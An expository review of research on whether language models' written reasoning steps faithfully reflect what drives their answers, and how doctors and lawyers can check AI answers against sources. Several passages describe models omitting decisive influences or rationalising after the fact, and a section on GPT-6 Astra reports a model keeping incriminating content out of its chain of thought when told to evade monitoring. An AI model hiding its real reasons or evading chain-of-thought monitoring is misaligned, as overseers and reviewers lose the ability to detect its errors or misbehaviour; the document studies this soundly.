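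Arcuschin and colleagues believe that the models often lean towards an answer first and then write steps to justify it. They found signs of this leaning in the models' internal activity before the steps began, but they concede that they have not settled the direction of cause. The wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason from those facts to the wrong answer. In that case, the written steps would be unsound but still faithful to how the model reached its answer.

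When the researchers read 227 of the pairs, they found that the most common problem for most models was altered facts, such as two different page counts for the same book. A professional with the right source would catch that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking usually gave the same reasoning both times and failed to reverse its answer, which a careful reader could catch without any source. A switch in standards is harder to catch. One model used the area of the city proper to support the answer that a city was smaller, and a larger measurement to support the opposite answer. Each argument can look reasonable on its own. Legal and medical questions often allow a similar choice of standard, and a reviewer who sees only one of the two answers can't see the contradiction.

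### Why the two kinds of rate differ

Arcuschin's 5.3% unfaithfulness rate for DeepSeek R1 cannot be compared directly with the 61% implied by Chen's 39% faithfulness rate, because the two have different denominators. The hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs they tried, including the great majority that showed no bias. The figures are closer when the hint test uses all hinted questions as its base. In Young's data, the models switched answers without acknowledging the hint on 3,115 of 29,880 hinted questions, or 10.4%.

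Even on a common base, the two experiments would measure different things. A hint test shows only whether the steps report the one influence that the researcher planted. The reversed questions reveal a bias that the researcher did not plant, but only when it is strong enough to make the model contradict itself. If a bias favours the right answer, or influences the model without changing either answer, the pair looks faithful. Neither rate estimates how often something missing from the steps decides the answer to a professional's question.

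### Disagreement over what to measure

In the hint test, a judge decides whether the steps "mention" the hint, and judges disagree. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A search for set phrases counted the hint as acknowledged in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three models to rule on the cases the search had missed raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the steps treated the hint as a reason for the answer, gave a rate of 69.7%.

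The published figures for DeepSeek R1 show how far apart the results can be.

| Measurement of DeepSeek R1 | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, phrase search | 91.6% |
| Young, phrase search and panel | 94.8% |

Young's three figures come from identical cases, so they differ only because the cases were judged differently. The other two studies also used different prompts, and Chen and colleagues tested a different version of the model. The choice of judge can change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models when the panel judges and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does.

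The judges disagreed most about hints that gave the user's opinion. The phrase search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. In 883 cases, the steps mentioned the opinion, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they did not rely on it. For example, the model might note that a professor favours C, go through the options and arrive at C for apparently independent reasons. Those steps explain the answer poorly if the professor's opinion decided it, but they still show a doctor that the opinion may have influenced the answer. Even a bare mention is quite useful to someone deciding whether to look further, so Claude Sonnet 4's lower figure may understate how useful the steps would be to a reviewer who could see them.

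Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful steps from incomplete ones. Any short account of a large computation must leave things out, and a hint might influence the answer through the steps without being mentioned in them.

To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. They took the original question and the question with the hint, along with the steps that the model had written for each, and then mixed them. Let p(question, steps) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives that question and those steps. Then:

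- direct effect = p(hinted question, original steps) − p(original question, original steps)
- indirect effect = p(original question, hinted steps) − p(original question, original steps)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.20. Adding the hint while keeping the old steps raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving out the hint but supplying the steps the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.40. In this example, most of the hint's influence passes through the steps, even if they never mention it.

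Zaman and Srivastava examined steps that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they found that it had an indirect effect on the answer, through the steps, in all three of their main models. When metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was mostly larger, which is consistent with steps written to suit a known answer. When the hint was a subtler pattern of black squares marking the right options in the examples, more of its influence passed through the steps. They also replaced whole chains of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in over 20% of the cases that the hint test had classed as unfaithful, so the steps in those cases had some effect on the answer.

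Another of their experiments is less persuasive here. They sampled many responses to the same hinted question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model, the chance was close to 90% with 16 samples when the hint was a professor's opinion. They take this to show that responses usually omit the hint because of compression. But a reviewer normally reads only one response, so a mention in another sample doesn't help her. The small models also almost never mentioned hints given as metadata or black squares, however many samples the team took.

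The three main models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions covered general knowledge and school science. Checks on two larger open-weight models gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. The judge used to detect mentions of the hint was right about only 36% of the mentions it reported, and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their analyses on steps that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

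Barez and colleagues answer that the hint test may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it remains dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava dispute the inference that steps that don't mention the hint played no part in the answer, but they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

The dispute matters to reviewers because an influence that works through the written steps is easier to guard against than one that acts directly on the answer, at least where a source settles the disputed step. Suppose the lawyer's remark that the claim is surely in time leads the model to write that the limitation period runs from discovery, and the model bases its answer on that rule. She can still check the rule against the statute. If the remark had acted directly on the answer, the steps she checked would have had little to do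 with it.

### Tasks too hard to do without the steps

A model can use a hint without writing anything down, because it only has to copy an option that somebody has already named. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gave this as a reason not to read too much into Chen's results. But if a problem needs a long series of dependent steps, the model may be unable to solve it unless it writes down the intermediate results.

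METR, a non-profit organization that tests advanced AI models, develops this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR recommends thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than as a story about the model's reasoning. For example, a person multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper needs the partial products, so her written work shows much of how she got the result. But if she already knows that seven eights are 56, she may write out a sum for a pupil without relying on it for her answer.

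METR tested whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor their models, and its experiments suggested that they might. A reviewer needs more than that. A developer watching for misconduct can succeed if some sign of it appears anywhere in the trace, but a lawyer checking the answer to a client's question needs to know whether the steps she can read include the particular fact that decided the answer.

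Barez and colleagues agree that written steps may be part of the computation on hard tasks, and they propose measuring faithfulness task by task. But they point out that a model might use its steps to reach an answer on one prompt and write steps that play no part in the answer on another. They also cite experiments in which models solved some problems better after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The extra text let the models do more computation, although it contained no argument. So even when a model needs to write something before it can answer, the text may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

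A professional may misjudge which tasks are hard for the model, and this argument depends on that difficulty. A model trained on many textbook descriptions of a rare syndrome can recognize it without working through any steps, even when a doctor would find the case hard. The same model may need to keep notes to reconcile dates across forty letters, which a paralegal may find tedious but easy. On this argument, the written steps would be a better guide to how the model reconciled the dates than to how it reached the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis seems to need more thought.

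### What the replies leave standing

None of the replies refutes the claim that written steps can omit a decisive influence. The measured rate at which models mention a hint that changed their answer varies with the model, the hint and the judge, but no model in the studies that measured it mentioned every such hint. So if the steps don't mention a reviewer's own remark, the order of the options or a quirk of the wording, she can't conclude that it had no effect. Zaman and Srivastava agree that their methods cannot verify that a chain of thought includes every factor that influenced the answer.

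Written steps affected the answer in many of the cases that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, so the stronger claim that the steps have no effect is not true in general. There is good reason to expect them to matter more on tasks that the model can't do without them. A figure such as 25% for how often models hide their reasons applies only to one model, one set of hints and one way of judging.

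A reader who has checked a model's written steps against the evidence, such as a patient's record, has reason to trust that answer but not the model's next one. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explains it from textbook medicine. They grant that the explanation would help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. But they fear that people will trust the model too much, and that systematic errors will come to light only when someone examines its actual computation.

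Some defenders of written steps reply that people rationalize too, and that nobody demands faithful accounts from them. Barez and colleagues answer, in part, that people's statements in critical fields are checked against documents and other direct evidence, whereas readers often accept a model's steps without such checks. An expert reviewer can do this checking. The criticism therefore applies most to readers who rely on the steps alone, and to the parts of an answer that documents cannot confirm or refute.

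### The newest models

Evidence is mixed on whether better models are more open about their reasons. Young's results offer some evidence that they are, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, acknowledged hints more often than the older DeepSeek R1 under all three methods of judging. But OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, has lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The accompanying system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

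These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, which lawyers and doctors don't do. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The overview includes no hint-test result, so it doesn't show how often Astra's steps would mention a diagnosis that a doctor had suggested. It is relevant to professional review only indirectly, in that a summary of the trace cannot include an influence that the trace left out.

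The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model reasons about being graded or monitored. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to stress that this measurement counts only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. The same limit applies to anyone who reads the steps to find out what influenced an answer.

Future model designs could make the written steps even less revealing. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which runs computation through the same layers repeatedly and lets the model do more of its work before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes several safety experts who were alarmed by this. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned in a form that people could not read, though they did not necessarily think that Astra's own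 reasoning had become harder to monitor. METR's argument would then be much weaker, because a model that can work through a hard problem internally no longer needs the scratchpad.

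## The view that experts should check sources instead of reasoning

An expert can often check whether a model's answer is right without knowing what determined it. In the limitation case, the statute and the client's file show whether the answer is right, whatever the model wrote. Some researchers conclude that experts should focus on material they can verify without trusting the model, such as a record, a scan or a quoted passage. On this view, the model's argument makes its answer more persuasive but does not help to prove it, because both come from the same system.

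### What makes an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) considers decisions in which an AI system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person has the final say. It argues that an explanation improves such decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Its main example is a maze. If a system reports only that the maze has a way out, a person must solve the maze herself, trust the system blindly or ignore it. If the system also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a route.

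The benefit of being able to check can be calculated. Suppose the model is right with probability *a* and the person, working alone, is right with probability *h*. If she can always tell whether the model's answer is right, she accepts the right answers and solves the other cases herself:

- accuracy with perfect checking = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the model is right only 10% of the time and the person 80% of the time. If the person can check the model's answers perfectly, together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, so even a very poor model helps a little. This formula assumes that the person does as well on the cases the model gets wrong as on the rest. Whatever their own ability, someone who checks perfectly will be at least as accurate as the model. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's steps were less accurate than GPT-4 alone, so the steps cannot have let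 them verify its diagnoses reliably.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone verify the answer. Those who want experts to check a model's written steps would agree, but the two sides disagree about how often explanations make answers checkable.

Fok and Weld think explanations rarely allow verification. They list 29 results from earlier experiments and judge that the explanation allowed it in only five. In all five, the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores, without explanations.

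The pattern fits the theory well, though Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Most of the experiments also used older systems that highlighted influential words or data and did not write out reasoning steps. Four of the five successful explanations were written rationales. The table is therefore evidence against arguments that people can't check, but it does not show that written arguments are useless.

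### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how much of a model's work to show someone who is checking facts. They asked people whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Their AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that they had trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each part of this output.

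The raters were paid members of the public, not experts. The team had selected them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The main experiment had ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the output.

The key comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, meaning at most 62% of its repeated attempts agreed on the verdict. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences. The table compares each form of assistance with unassisted work. Unassisted raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the assistant got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong.

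| What raters saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No significant change (64.0%) |
| Verdict alone | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without a confidence score | Better | No significant change |
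| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters only the quotations raised their overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. No other form of assistance produced a significant overall gain. Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together were right 69.8% of the time. Since they were right on 86% of the sentences the assistant got right, they must have been right on only about 45% of those it got wrong. Raters without assistance were right on far more of those sentences.

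This is strong evidence that a verdict with supporting material can mislead people. The evidence against reasoning itself is weaker. When raters saw reasoning and quotations but no verdict, they were less accurate on cases the assistant got wrong than they were without assistance, but the drop could have been due to chance. Across all cases, raters were not significantly more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and reasoning.

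In a later round, raters from the same pool had improved with practice and reached 74.1% accuracy on the low-confidence sentences without assistance. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with a confidence score reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues also paid a bonus for accuracy, but this did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts. If professionals resemble the practised raters, they may gain little from evidence they could have found themselves, and a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

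Quotations also took time to read, and every form of assistance made raters slower. This delay matters for a reviewer with many files, although in some kinds of work finding the relevant passage takes much longer than reading it.

### Cited recommendations in debt cases

A court can give a claimant a default judgment when the defendant does not respond to the claim. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had other errors that the claimant should have had to correct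 before judgment.

The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and cited Fok and Weld's argument as a reason for its design. For each legal requirement, the assistant retrieves pages from the court file and extracts relevant quotations and tables. A program looks for each extract in the original document and discards any that it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining extracts. The reviewer can open the page and see the cited passage highlighted.

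The team tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of 12 real cases. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less. The effect varied considerably between requirements.

| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
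|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Date of last payment and limitation period | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Amounts requested match the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last. The first three are also among the four requirements with the largest time savings, all of which involved searching many pages for particular facts. The case files averaged about 55 pages. This fits the argument from verifiability, since a student can confirm a date on a highlighted page much faster than she can find it.

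The 62% reduction in errors came mostly from students rejecting fewer valid claims. Only one set of counts fits the rates that Worledge and colleagues report. By those counts, unassisted students made 29 errors in 204 reviews on the balance requirement, wrongly rejecting 26 valid claims and missing 3 of 14 defects. With the assistant, they made 11 errors, wrongly rejecting 9 valid claims and missing 2 defects. On the limitation requirement, wrong rejections fell from 42 to 23 and missed defects from 3 to 1. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's steps also improved mainly by accepting more right answers.

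The requirement with the smallest gain in accuracy shows the opposite pattern. When students compared the amounts requested with the original complaint, they caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant's help, up from 11, but wrongly rejected 18 valid claims, up from 13. These changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure, but for a debtor whose creditor has asked for too much, the extra defects caught matter more than average accuracy.

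The experiment does not show how much the citations helped, because students with the assistant also received a recommendation and an explanation, while the comparison group had no AI assistance. On the balance and limitation requirements, the assistant alone was right in 94% and 87% of reviews, within about one percentage point of the students who used it. Those students could have done nearly as well by accepting every recommendation. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which suggests that they checked at least some of the time, but they also accepted a few wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly.

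The students were new to this work and had more than twice as much time per case as court staff. The result is promising for a document-heavy task with a fixed checklist. The team plans a year-long study at the court.

### Arguments for and against several answers

Sometimes the expert has the relevant texts and must decide which of several rules applies. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of choice with 450 lay participants in Germany. The participants reported illegal posts on a mock social network, as EU law allows users to do on real platforms, and chose which provision of German law each post violated.

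One group of 150 worked without assistance. Another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. The third received what the researchers call evaluative assistance, which gave arguments for and against several provisions without choosing one. Each participant with assistance reported one post for which the AI output was correct and another for which the researchers had planted an error. For example, the output might favour the provision on public incitement to crime when the post incited hatred against a group.

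When the output was wrong, 74.0% of participants with evaluative assistance chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. They did better even though the evaluative output also favoured the wrong provision, giving stronger arguments for it and often little more than placeholder text for the others. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one, the kind of error that a busy professional could easily miss.

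When the output was right, accuracy was 82.0% with evaluative assistance and 86.7% with a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants with evaluative assistance took longer (a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204) and did not write better reasons for their reports. So the assistance helped them choose the right provision but not explain why it applied, and lawyers need to do both.

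This experiment supports only part of the case for checking sources, because the evaluative assistance gave participants arguments but no independent source to check. The result suggests that an argument does less harm when the reader also sees arguments for other answers. The 28-point difference is between evaluative assistance and the single suggestion, so it may partly reflect how badly that suggestion misled people. Jain and colleagues compared assisted work with unassisted work and found that two opposing outputs neither helped nor harmed raters. The raters may have ignored these outputs, which were twice as long as any other form of assistance.

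### When a verdict does more good than harm

Both experiments involve the same trade-off. A verdict helps people when the model is right and misleads them when it is wrong, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is right. If a verdict adds *g* points of accuracy when the model is right and costs *l* points when it is wrong, it improves accuracy overall only when:

- share of cases the model gets right > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

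In the fact-checking study, adding the reasoning and verdict to the quotations helped by about 7 points when the assistant was right and hurt by about 19 when it was wrong, so the addition helps overall only if the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. In the reporting experiment, a single suggestion did 4.7 points better than evaluative assistance when the AI was right and 28 points worse when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right more than about 86% of the time for the single suggestion to be the better choice.

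These are rough figures from lay participants. The gain of 4.7 points may be due to chance, and the fact-checking rates come only from sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Jain and colleagues found that, where the model was more confident, some fuller forms of assistance worked better than quotations. So the finding that evidence alone worked best is most relevant to hard cases, where the model is often wrong, and should not be applied to every question a professional might ask.

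The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If following a wrong verdict would do more damage than missing the benefit of a right one, showing the verdict would be justified only if the model were right more often. A reviewer seldom knows how often a model is right on cases like the one she is reviewing. A high score on ordinary cases is weak evidence that the model is accurate on unusual ones, which are often the cases she most wants help with.

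### Questions that no source settles

Many professional questions have no answer that an expert can check directly. A doctor may have every test result and still have to weigh three diagnoses that each explain most of them. A lawyer can look up the rule that a driver must take reasonable care, but she can't look up whether this driver did so on an icy road at night. The advice to rely only on what they can verify therefore helps experts least with the questions that take the most expertise.

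Fok and Weld concede that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, and that explanations in medical applications usually don't make verification easy. They draw on research into how groups make decisions, which distinguishes tasks with a demonstrably correct answer from tasks that call for judgement. Even a demonstrable answer helps only if the person checking it knows enough to recognize it as correct.

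A correct citation can also support a bad inference. Fok and Weld contrast two answers, each shown with highlighted text that is quoted accurately. A passage from a trusted source stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm proves where he was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects does not prove that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

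The same problem arises in professional work. In the limitation case, the answer with the missing date could cite the statute and the file accurately and still be wrong. A model might also recommend a drug for a patient because a large trial found that it prevents strokes. The trial exists and the quotation is exact, but the researchers excluded people with severe kidney disease, which this patient has. A doctor who only confirms the quotation will miss the error. She also has to check whether the finding applies to her patient, which is an inference the model made.

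Fok and Weld reply that verification is a matter of degree. A drawing that shows 90% of the route through a maze would still save a person most of the work. Similarly, a source can settle a driver's speed, the state of the road and what courts have decided in similar cases, even if it doesn't settle whether he took reasonable care. The expert then has fewer facts in doubt when she makes that judgement herself.

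For the part that remains a judgement, Fok and Weld suggest, as a conjecture, presenting evidence for and against several options. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. A route to one exit can't show that the other two are farther away, but the shortest routes to all three would let a person compare them. By the same reasoning, a doctor would learn more from the findings for and against each of the three diagnoses than from a polished argument for one. The experiment on illegal posts gives this idea some support, though its participants were lay people choosing among legal provisions.

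The reply is persuasive, but it supports a weaker claim than that experts should check sources instead of reasoning. Sources can confirm the facts and rules, but the expert still has to judge whether the conclusion follows from them. The model's written steps may help her do so if they state an inference that a list of quotations would leave her to supply. In the drug example, a line such as "the trial's result applies to this patient" would give the doctor a claim to check against the trial's exclusion criteria.

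The remaining dispute is largely about when a doctor should read the model's argument. Fok and Weld cite evidence that people can become anchored to an explanation if they see it before forming their own view. A doctor could guard against this by reading the record and listing her own diagnoses before she opens the model's reasoning. That would take longer, and none of the three experiments tested whether it leads to better decisions.

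## Whether written steps drive the answer in medicine and law

When a doctor reads a model's reasoning, it matters whether the diagnosis depends on the written steps. If it does, an error in the steps is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Otherwise, the diagnosis may be right or wrong for reasons the steps don't give, and correcting the steps may not fix a wrong one. Some researchers study this with hint tests, which add an influence to the question. Others have removed or changed the steps and the facts behind them, mostly using medical exam questions.

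### Two tests, worked on the limitation case

Suppose the model answers the limitation question in three steps: (1) the limit is two years from discovery; (2) discovery was in month 3, so the period ends in month 27; and (3) the client filed in month 26. In a step-removal test, a researcher deletes one step at a time and asks the model to answer the question again using the other two. If the answer changes only when she deletes the step about the discovery date, one removal in three has changed it.

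Causal density is the average of this share over many questions:

- causal density = average over all questions of (steps whose removal changes the answer ÷ steps in the response)

If the model answers another question in five steps, and none of them changes the answer when removed, the causal density over the two questions is (33% + 0%) ÷ 2, or about 17%.

Some researchers run a slightly different test, in which they leave the steps alone and blank out the fact in the question. A model that loses only its own step about the discovery date can find the date in the question and redo the sum, but it can't do so if the date is missing from the question. If removing the date from the question changes the answer, the model needed the date, but it may not have needed the sentence it wrote about the date.

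A question-editing test changes a fact instead of removing it. The researcher moves the discovery from month 3 to month 5 and has the model answer from scratch. The period now ends in month 29, so the claim is still in time. The answer should stay the same, but the steps should now use month 5.

| | Answer stays "in time" | Answer changes to "out of time" |
|---|---|---|
| Steps mention month 5 | The steps follow the edit, and the answer is right | The steps follow the edit, but the answer is wrong |
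| Steps do not mention month 5 | Neither the steps nor the answer responds to the edit | The answer changes, and the steps do not show why |

The chain-decoupling rate is the share of edits that end in the lower left cell:

- chain-decoupling rate = edits after which the steps omit the new fact and the answer stays the same ÷ all edits

### Removing one step or fact at a time

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on three closed models from 2025, which outsiders can use but not download: ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, writing up to five steps and supporting each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced the quoted facts in the question with "REDACTED", one at a time, and asked the question again each time.

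Causal density was 10% for ChatGPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude, so the models gave the same answer about nine times in ten when a passage they had quoted was removed. These figures may slightly overstate how much the answers depended on the passages. The team ran the models at their default settings, which allow answers to vary between runs, and causal density counts every change as an effect of the removal.

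Afolabi and colleagues also claim that removing a step improved answers more often than it harmed them, and they take this as a sign that the steps were unfaithful. Their figures do not support the claim. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and made only 5% of right answers wrong, but the model had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. The table applies both rates to 100 questions, with one step removed from each.

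| Model | Right before removal | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Removals therefore did harm roughly two to five times as often as they helped. The paper gives Claude's loss of accuracy as 1 point in the main text and 8 points in the appendix. The same arithmetic on the table implies a loss of about 7.5 points, so the appendix is probably right.

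Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, removed sentences from models' own responses. They tested ten models on four tasks, including questions from the same medical exam collection. Claude Opus 4.6-R, then one of the most capable models available, wrote an average of 5.8 steps per medical question. Across 486 questions, removing one step changed its answer 1.7% of the time. The three other models with medical results behaved similarly.

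| Model | Medical questions | Removals that changed the answer | Single steps that recovered the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 486 | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 493 | 0.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 500 | 4.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 192 | 1.2% | 92.5% |

The last column comes from a companion test in which the researchers showed the model only one of its steps. GPT-OSS-120B has fewer questions because it answered most of the 500 with little or no reasoning, often giving just a letter.

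Basu and Chakraborty call such steps "decorative" and conclude that the model does not use them. That conclusion is less secure because the test can delete one step while leaving the answer in another. In the paper's main example, Claude diagnoses cholesterol embolization, a blockage of small vessels by fragments of arterial plaque. The last of its eleven steps names the diagnosis, so the model can still read it when any of the other ten is deleted. The published procedure discards very short sentences but does not mention removing a step that states the conclusion.

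Results like these also depend on the software that extracts the model's answers. In an early run on news topics, the software counted incidental uses of the word "world" as Claude's answer, and removing steps appeared to change 73% of answers. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the error, the figure was 3.5%.

The steps mattered more when a weaker model had to calculate. On school arithmetic, removing a step changed 55% of the answers from six small open-weight models, compared with under 11% for most of the large models. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. When the researchers removed the subtraction from the working of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it answered $32, the price of all 16 eggs. Claude still answered $18 whichever step they removed. This fits METR's argument that steps matter when a model can't do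 the task without them. It also suggests that a leading model may no longer need to write out sums, even when a professional would want to see the working.

Removing written steps changed only 3% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to medical questions. The effect therefore seems to depend on the subject as well as the size of the model, perhaps because medical exam questions mostly require pattern recognition.

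Researchers lack the raw traces of closed models, so they can run these tests only on the steps in the visible answer. A model that has already reasoned in a hidden trace might not need those steps, even if it depended heavily on the trace. The low figures for closed models are therefore evidence about the text that reviewers usually see.

### The correctness paradox

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether models depend more on their stated reasons when their answers are right. They gave 150 medical exam questions to six models, including GPT-4o-mini, the medical model MedGemma-27B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained to imitate the original). Each model named several clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked it again. Only 23.3% of the concepts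 affected the answer when removed.

The share was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach right answers by a shortcut and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

Uncertainty explains the pattern at least as well. A model that gives one option only slightly more probability than another may switch after almost any change to the question, and it is also more likely to be wrong. Answers to harder questions, defined as those that few of the models got right, were indeed more sensitive to removals, while answers that a model gave consistently over ten runs were less sensitive. Bolla and colleagues interpret that consistency as a sign of a stable shortcut, but a model that is highly confident for good reasons would also answer consistently.

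Random variation may account for part of the result. OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, gave a different answer in 27% of repeated runs when nothing had changed. Removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. If the removal runs were equally random, removing concepts had almost no effect on this model's answers.

The choice of concepts is also doubtful. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini lists DiGeorge syndrome as one of its concepts for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. This is the model's diagnosis, and the published summary of the case does not mention it. The paper counts the syndrome as a concept that drove the answer, but it is unclear what the researchers removed from the question to test its effect.

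The paradox shows that low causal density can accompany good performance, though it gives reviewers no reason to trust wrong-looking answers more. A hospital that chose a model because its answers changed easily when facts were removed might end up with the least reliable one.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. A single model's lists also overlapped by only about 3% to 14% from one run to the next, which weakens this evidence. The measure seems to reflect differences in wording as much as differences in reasoning.

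### When several reasons support one answer

The main objection to removal tests is that good reasons often overlap. The patient with cholesterol embolization has had a recent heart catheterization and now has mottled skin, kidney injury and a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. If any three of these four findings would settle the diagnosis, removing them one at a time will never change the answer. The causal density is then zero, which implies that none of the findings matters. Yet the answer depends entirely on them, and the diagnosis fails if any two are removed together.

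The published prompts from Afolabi and colleagues contain a clear example of this. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin and silver hair. The model quotes "recurrent bacterial infections" to support its first step, and the researchers blank out those words. But the next sentence of the question still says he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so an unchanged answer can't show that the model ignored that fact.

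Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps influence the answer. Jiang and colleagues make the same criticism, that the experiment cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information left in the text.

Basu and Chakraborty reply with their companion test. They argue that if each step alone recovers the answer, the model is not combining evidence from several steps, as a doctor would. They also shuffled the steps and found that the order seldom mattered. But the prompt they publish for the companion test, which comes from a film review task, contains the whole review as well as the single step, and they state that the medical prompts follow the same structure. Claude answered 93.4% of the medical questions correctly, so with the question in the prompt it could be expected to reach the same answer most of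 the time, whichever step it saw. The shuffling test has the same weakness, and order might not matter even if the model did combine the steps, since four findings support a diagnosis equally well in any order.

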